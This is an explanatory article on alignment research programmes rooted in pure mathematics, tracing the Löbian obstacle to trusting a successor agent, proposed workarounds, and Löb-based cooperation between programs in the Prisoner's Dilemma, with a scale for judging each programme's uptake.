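# Alignment research programmes that came from pure mathematics, and how far they were taken up

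## What it means for an alignment programme to come from mathematics

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people want, mainly systems more capable than today's. Daniel Filan, who hosts the research podcast AXRP, describes it as ensuring that the really smart AIs of the future will do what we want. Much of the field now experiments on existing systems, but a smaller part started from mathematics. Since about 2012, researchers have built alignment programmes on provability logic, on a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements, on imprecise probability, on category theory, on the informal estimates that mathematicians make before they have a proof, and on the algebraic geometry of statistical models. Some of this work is now applied to trained language models, and some remains entirely theoretical.

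A research programme is larger than a paper and smaller than a field, and the people in it share a question, a set of tools and a rough idea of what progress would look like. For example, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, speaking to Will Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, describes agent foundations as the broad project of finding a mathematical theory of what agents are and what they can do. Her own learning-theoretic agenda is one programme inside that project. It starts from the existing theory of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and tries to find and fill the gaps in it.

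### Pure mathematics and the mathematics of machine learning

Every machine-learning system depends on existing mathematics. Engineers use calculus to train it, linear algebra to run it and statistics to evaluate it. Pure mathematics is the part that mathematicians develop for its own sake and judge by proof. Few engineers need mathematical logic, algebraic geometry (the geometry of solution sets of polynomial equations) or category theory (the general study of how structures map to one another and combine). Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer who now works on alignment, told Filan in episode *31* of AXRP that when he first opened a book arguing that geometry is useful for statistics, he took it for a crazy theory and put it away.

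The boundary between mathematics and neighbouring fields is partly a matter of custom. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, Lionel Levine (2026) complains that mathematics has marginalised itself by assigning complexity theory, cryptography, numerical analysis and mathematical statistics to other fields. All six programmes count as mathematics under his broad definition, though at least two would be half statistics under a stricter one.

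Levine also identifies where mathematicians could help. He divides the making of an AI system into five stages: define the desired behaviour, measure it, train the system, test it and deploy it. Machine-learning researchers often concentrate on training and testing, and engineers on deployment, which leaves the first two stages to mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others. A mistake in those stages can do a lot of harm. If a company wants a content recommender to benefit its users, but never defines benefit and measures time spent on the platform instead, content that leaves people angry or addicted will score well. Most of the six programmes are attempts at a missing definition, for instance of justified trust between an agent and its successor, or of reasonable belief about a sentence nobody has proved.

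### Three senses of mathematical origin

An alignment programme can come from mathematics in different senses. It may rest on a theorem that mathematicians proved for other reasons, it may be a new theory with its own definitions and theorems, or its founder may be a mathematician who changed field. A programme can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Löb's theorem is the clearest case of alignment research borrowing a result from mathematics. The logician Martin Löb proved it in the 1950s. It says, roughly, that a formal system of arithmetic can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences that it can prove anyway. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft written for mathematicians, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied the theorem to an AI that must decide whether to approve a successor built like itself. The theorem itself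 is not in doubt, but AI systems may not satisfy its assumptions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing as early as 2013 that the obstacle the theorem poses does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

Infra-Bayesianism, by contrast, is a new theory, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. It builds on imprecise probability, which uses a range or set of probabilities instead of a single one. Economists already used that idea, but Kosoy told Filan that she had probably only heard of it vaguely when she began, and that the main novelty was connecting it with reinforcement learning. Such a theory need not come from a professional mathematician. Kosoy took a bachelor's degree in mathematics, went into the software industry, where she worked mostly on computer vision, founded a start-up and taught herself much of the rest.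 According to her profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*, at the mentoring programme MATS, she is now a doctoral student at the Technion, and her doctoral research is also her alignment research. The definitions in a new theory may turn out to be the wrong ones even if all its theorems are correct, a risk that mostly doesn't arise with borrowed theorems.

Daniel Murfet trained as a mathematician and later moved into AI safety. nLab, a wiki for category theorists, lists Amnon Neeman as his doctoral adviser. By his own account, he spent decades on derived categories and the mathematics around string theory, then some years on linear logic. He writes in his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. Before that he was at the University of Melbourne.

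Murfet, a geometer, brought singular learning theory to alignment, but Sumio Watanabe invented it. Watanabe's home page, *Sumio Watanabe*, lists a physics degree from Tokyo, a master's in mathematical science from Kyoto, a research post at the company Ricoh and a doctorate in engineering. Murfet told Filan that neural networks were among Watanabe's original reasons for developing the theory. So although singular learning theory uses some of the most abstract mathematics of the six programmes, a man who came through physics and industry proved its central theorems.

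Scott Garrabrant fits two of the descriptions. His user page on the wiki of the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, *User:Scott Garrabrant*, lists a doctorate in combinatorics from UCLA. His publication list on the MaRDI portal, *Scott M. Garrabrant*, includes *Logical Induction*, dated September 2016, as well as papers on counting permutation patterns. Logical induction is a new theory that does not rest on his results about permutations, so he presumably brought skill from combinatorics rather than results.

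Whether mathematics has helped alignment is at least three questions, and their answers could easily differ: whether old theorems apply to AI systems, whether the new definitions are good, and whether mathematicians make good alignment researchers.

### Proofs, beliefs, agents and networks

A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in an exact language. Each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the list without understanding it. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for statements about whole numbers. Logicians write $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$ to say that PA proves the sentence $\varphi$. Every proof can be encoded as a whole number, so PA can express this too, using the provability predicate $\Box$. The sentence $\Box\varphi$ states that some number encodes a PA proof of $\varphi$. Levine carefully distinguishes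 $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$, which is a claim we make about PA, from $\Box\varphi$, which is a sentence of arithmetic and can appear as a line in a PA proof.

Bayesian reasoning begins with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. These probabilities are the prior. Data $d$ then change the probability of each hypothesis $h$ by Bayes's rule, and the result is the posterior:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

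Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten, and both hypotheses start at 50%. Three heads in a row have probability 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.729 if it is biased, so the posterior probability of bias is 0.729/0.854, or about 85%. Bayesian updating works well when one of the hypotheses is true. If the tosses instead come from a machine that alternates heads and tails, the posterior converges on the fair coin, and the predicted chance of heads stays near 50% on every toss. Learning theorists call this situation, where none of the hypotheses is true, non-realizability, and infra-Bayesianism addresses it.

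Kosoy informally defined an agent for Petillo as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is in, and uses them to make long-term plans. She means this to cover humans and possible aliens as well as machines. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. Theorists usually represent the goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or by a reward that arrives step by step. Goals and beliefs both matter for safety, as Levine illustrates with a delivery drone. The drone can be used to carry a pizza or a bomb, and even if its goal is harmless, it may set the pizza down in traffic because its map is bad.

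A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes trillions, called parameters or weights. It consists of simple layers, each of which takes a list of numbers $x$ to $\sigma(Wx+b)$, where the entries of $W$ and $b$ are parameters and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function applied to each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of a layer is a neuron. The loss $L(w)$ measures how badly the network with parameters $w$ does on its data. A language model predicts the next word or word-fragment of a text, and its loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. This loss is close to zero if that probability was close to one, and about 1.4 if it was one in four. Training by gradient descent repeats a small step downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

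Different parameters can produce the same function. If $\sigma$ is the common choice $\max(0,x)$, doubling everything that feeds into a neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Two networks can also have the same low loss but compute different functions, which agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. This worries alignment researchers more. Levine's example comes from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent in a video game where the coin it had to collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, which no longer guaranteed reaching the coin once the coin could lie elsewhere.

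Singular learning theory takes the Bayesian approach of treating each setting of a model's parameters as a hypothesis and putting a prior on the settings. Gradient descent does not compute a posterior, so a theorem about the posterior does not automatically hold for a trained network.

### A scale of uptake

Uptake is the use of a programme's ideas or tools by people other than its originators. It comes in degrees, and five steps are enough to compare the programmes:

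1. Only the originators develop the programme.
2. Other theorists use it, by proving results in it or building on its definitions.
3. The originators apply it to trained networks.
4. Independent empirical groups apply it, to networks and questions of their own choosing.
5. Developers or evaluators use it in training or assessing frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

A programme's step is the highest one for which there is a documented case. Step 3 is not strictly uptake, since it involves nobody new, but experimenters have little reason to adopt a tool that its inventors have never tried on a network. Programmes can skip steps. For example, a measuring tool may spread among experimenters while hardly any other theorists work on the theory behind it.

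When an alignment programme borrows its mathematics, it is unclear who its originators are. It is sensible to count the people who brought the mathematics to alignment. If only the people who developed the mathematics counted, Watanabe would be the only originator of singular learning theory, and every experiment by Murfet and his collaborators would count as independent confirmation.

Funding does not count as use. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, reports that David Dalrymple has £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI at the British research agency ARIA and is very interested in using category theory there. Baez (2025) later added, in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, that ARIA largely funds the new British branch of the Topos Institute, a category-theory research organisation. He thinks the attraction is that software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible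 and easier to verify formally. A large grant is evidence that a funder finds this argument plausible, but not that the tools work.

The scale does not measure whether work changed the questions people ask, which is how some of this work succeeds. When Filan asked Kosoy why non-realizability was important for alignment, for instance, her first answer was "de-confusion": working out what it means for a learner to operate in a world that none of its hypotheses describes. Embedded agency is another example. The classical theory of reinforcement learning treats an agent as an input channel and an output channel, and leaves out the physical world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind much of the early mathematical work, promoted the question of how to reason about an agent that is part of its own environment. A researcher who took up that question but used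 none of MIRI's theorems would not count towards any of the scale's five steps.

The scale does not measure recruitment either. Murfet told Filan that when he first looked at the alignment literature, the parts he could follow at once, as a mathematician, were things like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's work, though he thought both were far from his own subject. Still, some mathematicians probably stay in the field because they find work there that they can read. The scale also leaves out use outside alignment. Statisticians, for example, already use Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion to compare models.

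A more serious complaint is that steps 3 to 5 favour programmes about neural networks. Kosoy deliberately leaves deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) aside. She told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical theory of why it works, that future AI may use different algorithms, and that she wants a theory that also covers humans. By her own standards, a low position on the scale is not a failure at this stage. This is a reasonable defence of her choice of problem, but it does less to show that the theory is right, because mistakes are hard to find in a theory that has no contact with existing systems.

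### The six programmes

Age also matters, since the oldest programme has had about ten years longer than the youngest to find users. Deciding when each one began takes some judgement. Watanabe's book on singular learning theory appeared in 2009, but the alignment programme based on it began in mid-2023, when Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others made the theory into a plan for studying how structure forms in a network during training. The natural starting point for heuristic arguments is *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center.

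Alignment work based on category theory has no obvious founding text. One candidate is a summit report from the Topos Institute, which argued that central notions of AI safety, such as agency and control, still lacked a good mathematical abstraction. It recommended category theory because of its record of giving insight into complex structures. Dalrymple's (davidad's) 2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, is a stronger candidate because his ARIA programme grew out of it. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated.

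| Programme | Mathematical field | First alignment text | Main people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provability logic | Mathematical logic | *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, draft (2013), after a workshop in November 2012 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Barász, Paul Christiano |
| Logical induction | Logic and probability | *Logical Induction* (2016) | Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI |
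| Infra-Bayesianism | Imprecise probability and learning theory | A sequence of online posts (from 2020) | Vanessa Kosoy, Alex Appel |
| Category theory | Category theory | *An Open Agency Architecture*, draft (2022) | David Dalrymple; Brendan Fong and the Topos Institute |
| Heuristic arguments | Probability and proof theory | *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) | Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman, Mark Xu |
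| Singular learning theory | Algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics | The developmental interpretability agenda (2023) | Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel; mathematics by Sumio Watanabe |

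## 2012–2015: Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

An AI system that can rewrite its own code or build a successor has to judge whether the result will serve the same goals. It usually cannot check each of the successor's future decisions in advance, because an improved successor is meant to know or work out things the original has not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled this judgement with agents that act only on formal proofs. They refined the model at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, and their central difficulty was Löb's theorem.

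### The proof of Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, for any sentence $\varphi$, if $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$ then $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$. This is surprising because one might expect PA to prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" for every sentence $\varphi$.

The proof needs three facts about the provability predicate, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

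- **D1.** If $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$, then $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi$. A proof is a finite object, and PA is strong enough to check it.
- **D2.** $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$. Given a proof of an implication and a proof of its first half, one can join them into a proof of the second half.
- **D3.** $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$. This is D1 again, but now as a theorem of PA itself.

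It also needs a self-referential sentence. By a standard construction of Gödel's, there is a sentence $\psi$ for which PA proves $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$. In effect $\psi$ reads "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". Now suppose that $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Each line below is then a theorem of PA:

1. $\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, which is half of the equivalence.
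2. $\Box(\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi))$, by D1.
3. $\Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, by D2.
4. $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$, by D2 again.
5. $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, by D3.
6. $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$, from lines 4 and 5.
7. $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. $\psi$, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. $\Box\psi$, by D1.
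10. $\varphi$, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 7. If $\varphi$ is a plain falsehood such as $0=1$, then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and by the theorem PA can prove this only if it also proves $0=1$. Levine notes that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### A parent, a successor and one action

Suppose a program controls a dam and takes an action only when it has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to hand control to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, but has a faster processor and will have data on next spring's water levels. In this simplified case, the successor can only open the sluice gate or leave it shut, and leaving it shut is harmless.

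Let $b$ be the sentence "the successor opens the gate" and $G$ the sentence "the valley stays dry". Before handing over, the parent must prove $b \to G$. It can read the successor's code, so it knows that the successor will open the gate only after finding a proof of $b \to G$. That gives it

$$b \to \Box(b \to G).$$

To approve the successor, the parent needs to prove that if there is a proof that opening the gate is safe, then opening the gate is safe. In symbols, this is $\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that sentence only if it already proves $b \to G$. The parent can therefore approve the successor only if PA can already prove, without next spring's readings, that opening the gate is safe.

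The parent could not list all of a real successor's possible actions beforehand, so it would need the general principle $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, which logicians call the soundness of the system. But if a system proves this for every sentence, then by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence, including $0=1$. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They also argued that trust in a successor should never depend on predicting exactly what it will do, and named this requirement the Vingean principle.

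The obstacle also arises outside self-modifying machines. In a 2014 MIRI interview, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, imagines an engineer who must prove that a spaceship will not blow up before she builds it. She writes a program to fill in the tedious details of the proof, proves that the program works, and runs it. The program reports success. If she reasons strictly within one formal system, she knows that a proof exists but can't conclude that the ship is safe until she checks the proof line by line.

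An obvious repair is to let the engineer build the ship also when she can prove that a proof of its safety exists. In Weaver's counterexample, the engineer can show that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved conjecture) is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the hypothesis is false. She then knows that either the ship is safe or its safety is provable, but she doesn't know which, so she meets neither condition for building it.

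### Weaker successors, and an unknown number

PA cannot prove that PA is sound, but a stronger system can. Let $\mathrm{PA}_1$ be PA together with every sentence of the form "if PA proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", let $\mathrm{PA}_2$ add the same principle for $\mathrm{PA}_1$, and so on. A parent that reasons in $\mathrm{PA}_1$ can approve a successor that reasons in PA, but each generation must then reason in a weaker system than the last. A parent that starts at $\mathrm{PA}_{100}$ can have a hundred generations of descendants, and the last of them cannot approve a successor. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because the levels would be indexed by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The weakening also conflicts with the aim of self-improvement, which is for successors to become better reasoners.

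Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism keeps all the generations at the same strength. In a simplified form, it adds to PA a name $\kappa$ for some whole number, without fixing which one, and the following principle for every formula $\varphi$:

$$\Box\varphi(\kappa) \to (\kappa > 0 \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)).$$

Here $\Box$ refers to the new system, so the system partly trusts itself. If it proves something about $\kappa$, then the same holds for $\kappa - 1$, provided that $\kappa$ is not zero. This principle is safe because it is trivially true when $\kappa = 0$, and if all the axioms are true when $\kappa = k$, they are also true when $\kappa = k+1$. It does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system proves its own consistency only on the condition that $\kappa > 0$, which it cannot prove.

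At the dam, the rule would now be to act only on a proof that there will be no flood for the next $\kappa$ steps. If the successor acts on such a proof, the parent can conclude that there will be no flood for $\kappa - 1$ steps after the successor takes over. The parent can check the present step directly, which brings the total to $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and since the reasoning holds for any value of $\kappa$, the valley is safe for any finite length of time.

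This works for goals of avoiding something but not for goals of achieving something, which need a real proof in the case $\kappa = 0$, where the parent has no grounds for trust. Some such restriction is probably unavoidable. Suppose the goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. An agent with full trust in its copies can leave the button to the next copy, which can leave it to the one after, and so on, so that nobody ever presses it. Weaver calls this the procrastination problem. He had already remarked that the solutions in the *Tiling Agents* draft had a "nonstandard flavor", meaning roughly that they rely on numbers that behave as if they were infinite. He told MIRI that by February 2014 Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had proved a theorem that made precise his suspicion that only such solutions exist.

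### Assertible instead of true

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, changed the condition for an agent to act from provability to assertibility. He had been publishing on truth and circularity since 2009, and when he read the draft he immediately thought his ideas about assertibility should apply. He calls a statement assertible if one can assert it with perfect rational justification, which is a looser condition than provability in a fixed system. A consistent system may prove $A(0)$, $A(1)$, $A(2)$ and so on separately without proving "for all $n$, $A(n)$", but if every instance is assertible, so is the general statement.

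Weaver adds a predicate for this notion, here written $\mathbb{A}$. His systems contain the law $\varphi \to \mathbb{A}[\varphi]$ but not its converse, and they allow one to infer $\mathbb{A}[\varphi]$, but not $\varphi$ itself, from the fact that $\varphi$ is provable. Löb's theorem still holds, but the engineer's problem disappears if she may build the ship once its safety is assertible. The same is true in the Riemann case, since she can infer that the ship's safety is assertible from either "the ship is safe" or "there is a proof that the ship is safe".

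The solution is less satisfying for successors. A parent that accepts nine nested $\mathbb{A}$s can approve a successor that requires eight, which can approve one that requires seven. The proof system no longer gets weaker, but the chain still ends. Weaver makes it infinite by starting from a nonstandard number of $\mathbb{A}$s.

Leaving out the converse law, that assertible sentences are true, also has a drawback. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, explains the omission with the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". With the converse law, one could prove this sentence, which would make it assertible and so false. Without the law there is no contradiction, and Weaver proves that his new system is consistent. But within the system one cannot rule out that $0=1$ is assertible, because assuming that it isn't leads to a contradiction.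 If $0=1$ were assertible, every sentence that counts as meaningful would be too. An engineer who builds on assertibility alone therefore relies on something her system cannot confirm, which is close to her original problem. Weaver himself told MIRI that something essential seemed to be missing from the description of the problem, and that he preferred Fallenstein's approach among the existing ones.

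### Probability instead of truth

Christiano's approach also started from a classical limit, Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. If it could, it would also contain a sentence that denies its own truth. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barász found a loophole: a language can contain its own probability function. They require a function $P$ from sentences to probabilities that satisfies a reflection principle, here for any rational numbers $a$ and $b$:

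$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P(\text{``}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{''}) = 1.$$

So $P$ assigns probability 1 to statements that give its own values to any finite precision, but not exactly. This is enough to avoid the paradox. Take a sentence $G$ that says "$P(G) < 1$". If $P(G)$ were, say, 0.7, the principle would make $P$ assign probability 1 to "$P(G) < 0.8$", and hence to $G$, which contradicts the value of 0.7. So $P(G)$ must be 1. $P$ then assigns probability 1 to the statement that $P(G)$ is less than 1, and also to the statements that it exceeds 0.99, 0.999 and every other rational number below 1. These statements are consistent with each other, and although the first is false, its error is smaller than any positive rational number.

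The result attracted some interest as mathematics, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records that Christiano presented it at Harvard that October. It was an incomplete solution to the successor problem. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable $P$ exists without giving a way to compute it. (*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes how logical inductors, which are computable, later achieved a version of the same self-knowledge in the limit.) More importantly, the principle is about a single, fixed set of beliefs. A parent at the dam has to trust beliefs that the successor will form later, from evidence the parent has not seen, and knowing its own present probabilities precisely does not provide that trust.

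### The objection that real systems do not act on proofs

Hardly any AI system in 2013 chose its actions by proving theorems about them, and today's language models don't either. One critic raised this point in the comments under Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He wrote that a self-improving AI could equally be modelled on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions. He argued that if there were something like ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted.

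Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and defended it mainly by analogy with chess. He argued that knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, but someone who could not describe how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power would be confused about chess itself. Similarly, someone who cannot say how an idealised agent could trust its successor is unlikely to work this out for a realistic one.

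He also had a reason for starting with proofs. If each self-modification carries an independent risk of disaster, the total risk grows with every rewrite. A system that rewrote itself ten thousand times, with a one in ten thousand chance of disaster each time, would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. Proofs do not accumulate risk in this way, because anything proved from true axioms is also true. Logic describes most of the world badly, but it is better suited to computer chips because they are unusually predictable.

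Another commenter described the problem without mentioning proof. They argued that a sophisticated agent should be able to examine itself, recognise that it will change its beliefs as evidence comes in, and expect to make better decisions as a result. On this reading, the draft was about self-trust in general, and Peano arithmetic was only the setting where the difficulty could be stated exactly.

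The chess analogy holds only in part, because the rules of chess are the same for limited and unlimited players, whereas the Löbian obstacle depends on the idealisation. Replacing "provable" with "at least 99% probable" makes the second derivability condition fail, since an agent can be 99% sure of an implication and 99% sure of its first half but only 98% sure of its second half. The proof of Löb's theorem then breaks down at line 3, so the difficulty that took up the first half of the draft does not carry over to agents that act on probabilities.

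Yudkowsky expected worse problems for agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that relies on proofs can have one component suggest actions and another accept any that come with a proof, because a valid proof stays valid whatever the agent learns later. This arrangement fails with probabilities, which new evidence can lower. Agents with limited computing power raise a further problem, because they cannot search for the best successor, and a rule of accepting any adequate one is too weak. The draft stated both problems without solving either, though Yudkowsky fairly counted being able to state them as progress.

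### What later work took from it

Theorists kept trying variants for several years. LessWrong's index page on *tiling agents* lists a variant with transfinite parameters from May 2014, a paraconsistent one (which tolerates contradictions) from April 2015, and a June 2018 post on why tiling is hard for logical inductors.

The fullest recent attempt, by Demski and colleagues, keeps the Vingean principle but drops the proofs. They define trust as one agent preferring not to modify another when it has the chance. This definition covers an AI and its successor, people deciding whether to trust an AI, and an AI that is content to let people shut it down.

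Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. Any policy that involves self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't, so if only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes a single choice has no later decision to trust.

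In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with its memory wiped in between, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, and can then prove that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But they admit that the proof relies too heavily on this assumption, which is close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They describe the results as sketches, a long way from practical advice.

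In 2026 researchers mostly acknowledge the obstacle as a known limit and work around it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the formal barriers to recursive self-improvement and replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the tiling papers as related to its own result that no universal procedure can certify improvements. This result resembles Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do. But it concerns the relation between an agent and a proposed modification, not a single program, and the argument for it uses explicit fixed-point constructions instead of Rice's theorem.

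This work is at step 2 on the scale of uptake. The clearest case is Weaver, who came from outside MIRI and proved new results on the problem. Apparently no one has documented applying the tiling results to a trained network. Löb's theorem was used more successfully in programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, where its conclusion helps rather than hinders.

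## 2014–2026: programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used Löb's theorem to design programs that cooperate when each can read the other's source code. They worked this out at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, starting from an unpublished proof by Vladimir Slepnev. The subject is now called open-source game theory.

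### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With typical payoffs, both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the one-shot version, the players meet only once, so neither can punish the other later.

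Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. The owners then play a game of their own, in which each chooses a program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither owner would gain by replacing their own. One example is two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If one owner switches to a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and that owner gets at most 1.

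CliqueBot is unexploitable, which means it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it also defects against a copy of itself with one extra comment, or a translation of itself into another programming language. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent will do, however the opponent is written. It can't simply run the opponent's code to find out, because two programs that do this will run each other forever.

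### How two FairBots cooperate

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each seems to need the other to cooperate first, which suggests that both will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and that none solved it at first.

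Let $A$ be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and $B$ the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". PA can read off from the two programs that $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" yields a proof of each half, so PA also proves

$$\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B).$$

By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $A \land B$. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. There is no infinite regress, because the proof uses only the rule that each program follows, without tracing either program's search step by step.

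An implication of this form can be proved here from the programs' own code, whereas the parent at the dam had no independent way to prove one. The theorem's conclusion therefore follows. The two FairBots can be written differently and can even use different proof systems, provided that the systems share a strong enough common part.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it won't, so formally it is a CooperateBot. Cooperating with it would mean going out and infecting friends, which nobody would do for the virus's sake.

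Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

### Deciding a match level by level

Barasz and colleagues call FairBot and PrudentBot modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable, so a short formula with $\Box$ describes it completely. For FairBot and an opponent $X$, the formula is

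$$[\mathrm{FairBot}(X) = C] \leftrightarrow \Box[X(\mathrm{FairBot}) = C].$$

CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it looks at its opponent's text.

Provability logic is enough to work out how two modal agents play. It has $\Box$ and the usual "and", "or" and "not", but no numbers. Unlike arithmetic, it has an algorithm that can decide every question. Two of the six authors wrote a program that checked the paper's results this way.

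The calculation can also be done by hand. Every sentence gets a truth value at each of the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence $\Box\varphi$ is true at a level if $\varphi$ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every sentence that starts with $\Box$ is true there. The real outcome is the value that a sentence keeps from some level onwards.

- **FairBot against FairBot.** At level 0, "the other FairBot provably cooperates" is true, so both cooperate. At level 1, each checks level 0, finds cooperation there and cooperates. The same happens at every later level, so the outcome is mutual cooperation.
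- **FairBot against DefectBot.** "DefectBot cooperates" is false at every level. At level 0, FairBot cooperates anyway, because everything counts as provable. At level 1 it checks level 0, where DefectBot defected, so it defects, and it does so at every later level too. The outcome is mutual defection.

Level 0 represents the possibility, which PA cannot rule out, that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In that case FairBot would find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates. PA alone therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can, because its extra axiom excludes level 0. PrudentBot needs PA+1 for the same reason. If it made its second check in PA, neither of two PrudentBots could prove that the other defects against DefectBot, so both would defect.

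In the table below, each entry gives the action of the program on the left first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

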